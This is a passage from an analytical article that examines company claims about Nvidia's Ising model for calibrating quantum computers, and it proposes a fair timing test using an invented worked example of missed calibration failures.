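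Q-CTRL launched Boulder Opal Scale Up in May 2025, according to The Quantum Insider's *Q-CTRL Partners with QuantWare & TreQ for Autonomous Calibration Solutions* (2025). The software is built around a state machine, a program with defined stages and rules for moving between them. When an experiment fails, the program diagnoses the problem, takes targeted measurements and tries again with better settings, as Q-CTRL's *Quantum computer autocalibration* explains. The software could therefore already do much of what Nvidia proposes for an agent with Ising. Ising might improve the diagnoses, especially after training on a customer's own hardware, but Guilmart and Shih present this as a future possibility. On the published evidence, the 21-qubit result came entirely from Q-CTRL's own software.

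On a separate page for QuantWare customers, Q-CTRL advertises that it can completely characterise a chip in under 20 minutes, and doesn't mention Ising. Characterisation means measuring a chip's properties, so it may involve less work than the start-up process that took a few hours. But if the figure is right, a plot-reading model could save at most a few minutes on that task.

### What Aegiq automated

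Aegiq's evidence is more direct because the company used Ising on a working machine. In the text The Quantum Insider republished in June 2026, Aegiq reported a threefold reduction in weekly engineering time on Artemis, its photonic quantum computer.

The agent maintains the machine's light source. Artemis produces photons with quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can emit one photon at a time. The agent adjusts several hardware settings to balance three properties: brightness (how often a photon comes out), purity (how rarely two come out together) and indistinguishability (how closely the photons match). Improving one can make another worse, so balancing them used to take specialists' time. Aegiq says the agent reaches the target values and that non-specialists can now run the calibration. Aegiq has not yet automated many of the machine's other components and workflows.

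The company doesn't give the hours before or after, so engineering time could have fallen from 30 hours a week to 10, or from three to one. It also doesn't say whether calibration itself got faster. If an engineer used to spend three hours on a calibration, and the agent takes four hours but needs only one hour of the engineer's attention, engineering time falls threefold even though the machine spends longer in calibration. It is unclear whether Aegiq counted the time of the non-specialists who took over some of the work.

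Aegiq's comparison is with manual tuning. The company argues that traditional algorithms struggle to interpret the data and balance the competing goals, but it hasn't published a test against one. It also hasn't published a test of the same agent with another model in place of Ising. The time saving shows that the whole system is useful, but not how much of that saving comes from Nvidia's model.

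### Electrons on helium and spins in silicon

EeroQ, which builds qubits from electrons floating on liquid helium, tested Ising with the AI company Conductor Quantum. EeroQ and Conductor (2026) describe a proof of concept in which an agent, given a plain-English prompt, repeated an electron-detection experiment with different settings on a real chip and plotted the results. The system also used Conductor's own AI models. The companies did not say how long the work took. Conductor has also offered Ising as a hosted service, but its *NVIDIA Ising Calibration* documentation is now labeled "Deprecated".

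Diraq, which was on neither of Nvidia's April lists, makes qubits from the spins of electrons in silicon. It uses Ising to analyse charge stability maps, plots that show how the electrons on a chip rearrange as the control voltages change. Diraq says manual calibration used to take a year of an expert's time and that it can now train calibration models in days. The two times aren't comparable, because one is for calibrating qubits and the other is for training software. Diraq attributes the improvement to models running on an Nvidia processor it installed in May 2025, and says it has only now introduced Ising to improve those models.

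### A fair test

A laboratory could answer this question for its own hardware by timing different methods as they calibrate the same chip. Before each run, it would erase the stored settings and restart the electronics so that every method starts from the same state. Each method would run until it reached the same target, such as 99.9% fidelity for every single-qubit gate and 99% for every two-qubit gate. Otherwise, a method could look fast because it stopped early.

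The comparison should include an expert, the laboratory's best scripted routine and an agent with Ising. Running the same agent with numerical checks instead of Ising would show what the plot-reading model adds. The expert should not have tuned the chip before or seen the other methods' settings. The laboratory should vary the order of the runs, because the chip may drift between them. In *Vibe Calibration*, the median qubit frequency drifted by only 85 kilohertz in 72 hours, so runs a few days apart on similar hardware should still be comparable.

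The laboratory should record three things:

- **Total time**, from the first command until every qubit and gate meets the target, including any repairs.
- **Human minutes**, including time spent writing prompts, answering the agent's questions, moving cables and checking results.
- **Undetected failures**, meaning failed experiments that the method accepted as successes.

Undetected failures are the hardest to count because the method's log lists them as successes. To find them, someone who doesn't know which method produced the settings should measure the chip again after calibration. The laboratory can also introduce faults deliberately, such as a wrong starting frequency or a sweep range that is too narrow, and check which methods detect them.

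### How missed failures use up the time saved

Take an invented chip with 20 qubits that needs 24 experiments per qubit, or 480 in total. Assume that a tenth of them, 48, fail at first. Each method catches most of these failures and repeats the experiments during its first pass. But each failure it misses leaves a wrong setting in the machine, and an expert later needs two hours to trace the problem and redo the steps that relied on it. Sample results might look like this:

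| Method | First pass | Human time in first pass | Missed failures | Repair time | Total time | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 16 hours | 16 hours | 1 | 2 hours | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Scripted routine | 7 hours | 3 hours | 4 | 8 hours | 15 hours | 11 hours |
| Agent, few misses | 4 hours | 0.5 hours | 2 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Agent, more misses | 4 hours | 0.5 hours | 7 | 14 hours | 18 hours | 14.5 hours |
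| Agent, many misses | 4 hours | 0.5 hours | 10 | 20 hours | 24 hours | 20.5 hours |

The agent's first pass always takes four hours, compared with two working days for the expert. Overall, the agent saves a lot of time when there are two missed failures. With seven, it is no faster than the expert and slower than the script. With ten, it takes six hours longer than the expert and uses more human time. If the laboratory timed only the first pass, it could report a cut from days to hours in all three cases.

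The agent is faster than the expert overall only if

extra failures missed by the agent < (expert's first pass − agent's first pass) / repair time per failure

Here the right-hand side is (16 − 4)/2 = 6, so the agent must miss fewer than six more failures than the expert.

Missing ten of 48 failures is a rate of 21%, which is realistic for a model that reads plots without other checks, given the bias towards declaring success that Cao and colleagues found. Version 1 of Ising Calibration may have missed an even larger share of the failures in QCalEval, but that test deliberately includes some failures that are rare in practice, and numerical checks would catch some of the mistakes.

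The result also depends on how quickly the laboratory can find a wrong setting. If an automatic test at the end identified the faulty qubit and each repair took only 30 minutes, fixing ten missed failures would take five hours. The agent would then finish in 9 hours, compared with 16.5 for the expert. A laboratory might therefore gain more from a good final test than from a slightly better model.

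One run per method would not be enough. With 48 failures, the difference between missing two and missing seven is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. Four runs of each method would raise that to about 3.6 if the failures in different runs are independent. Planting different faults in each run would help make them independent.
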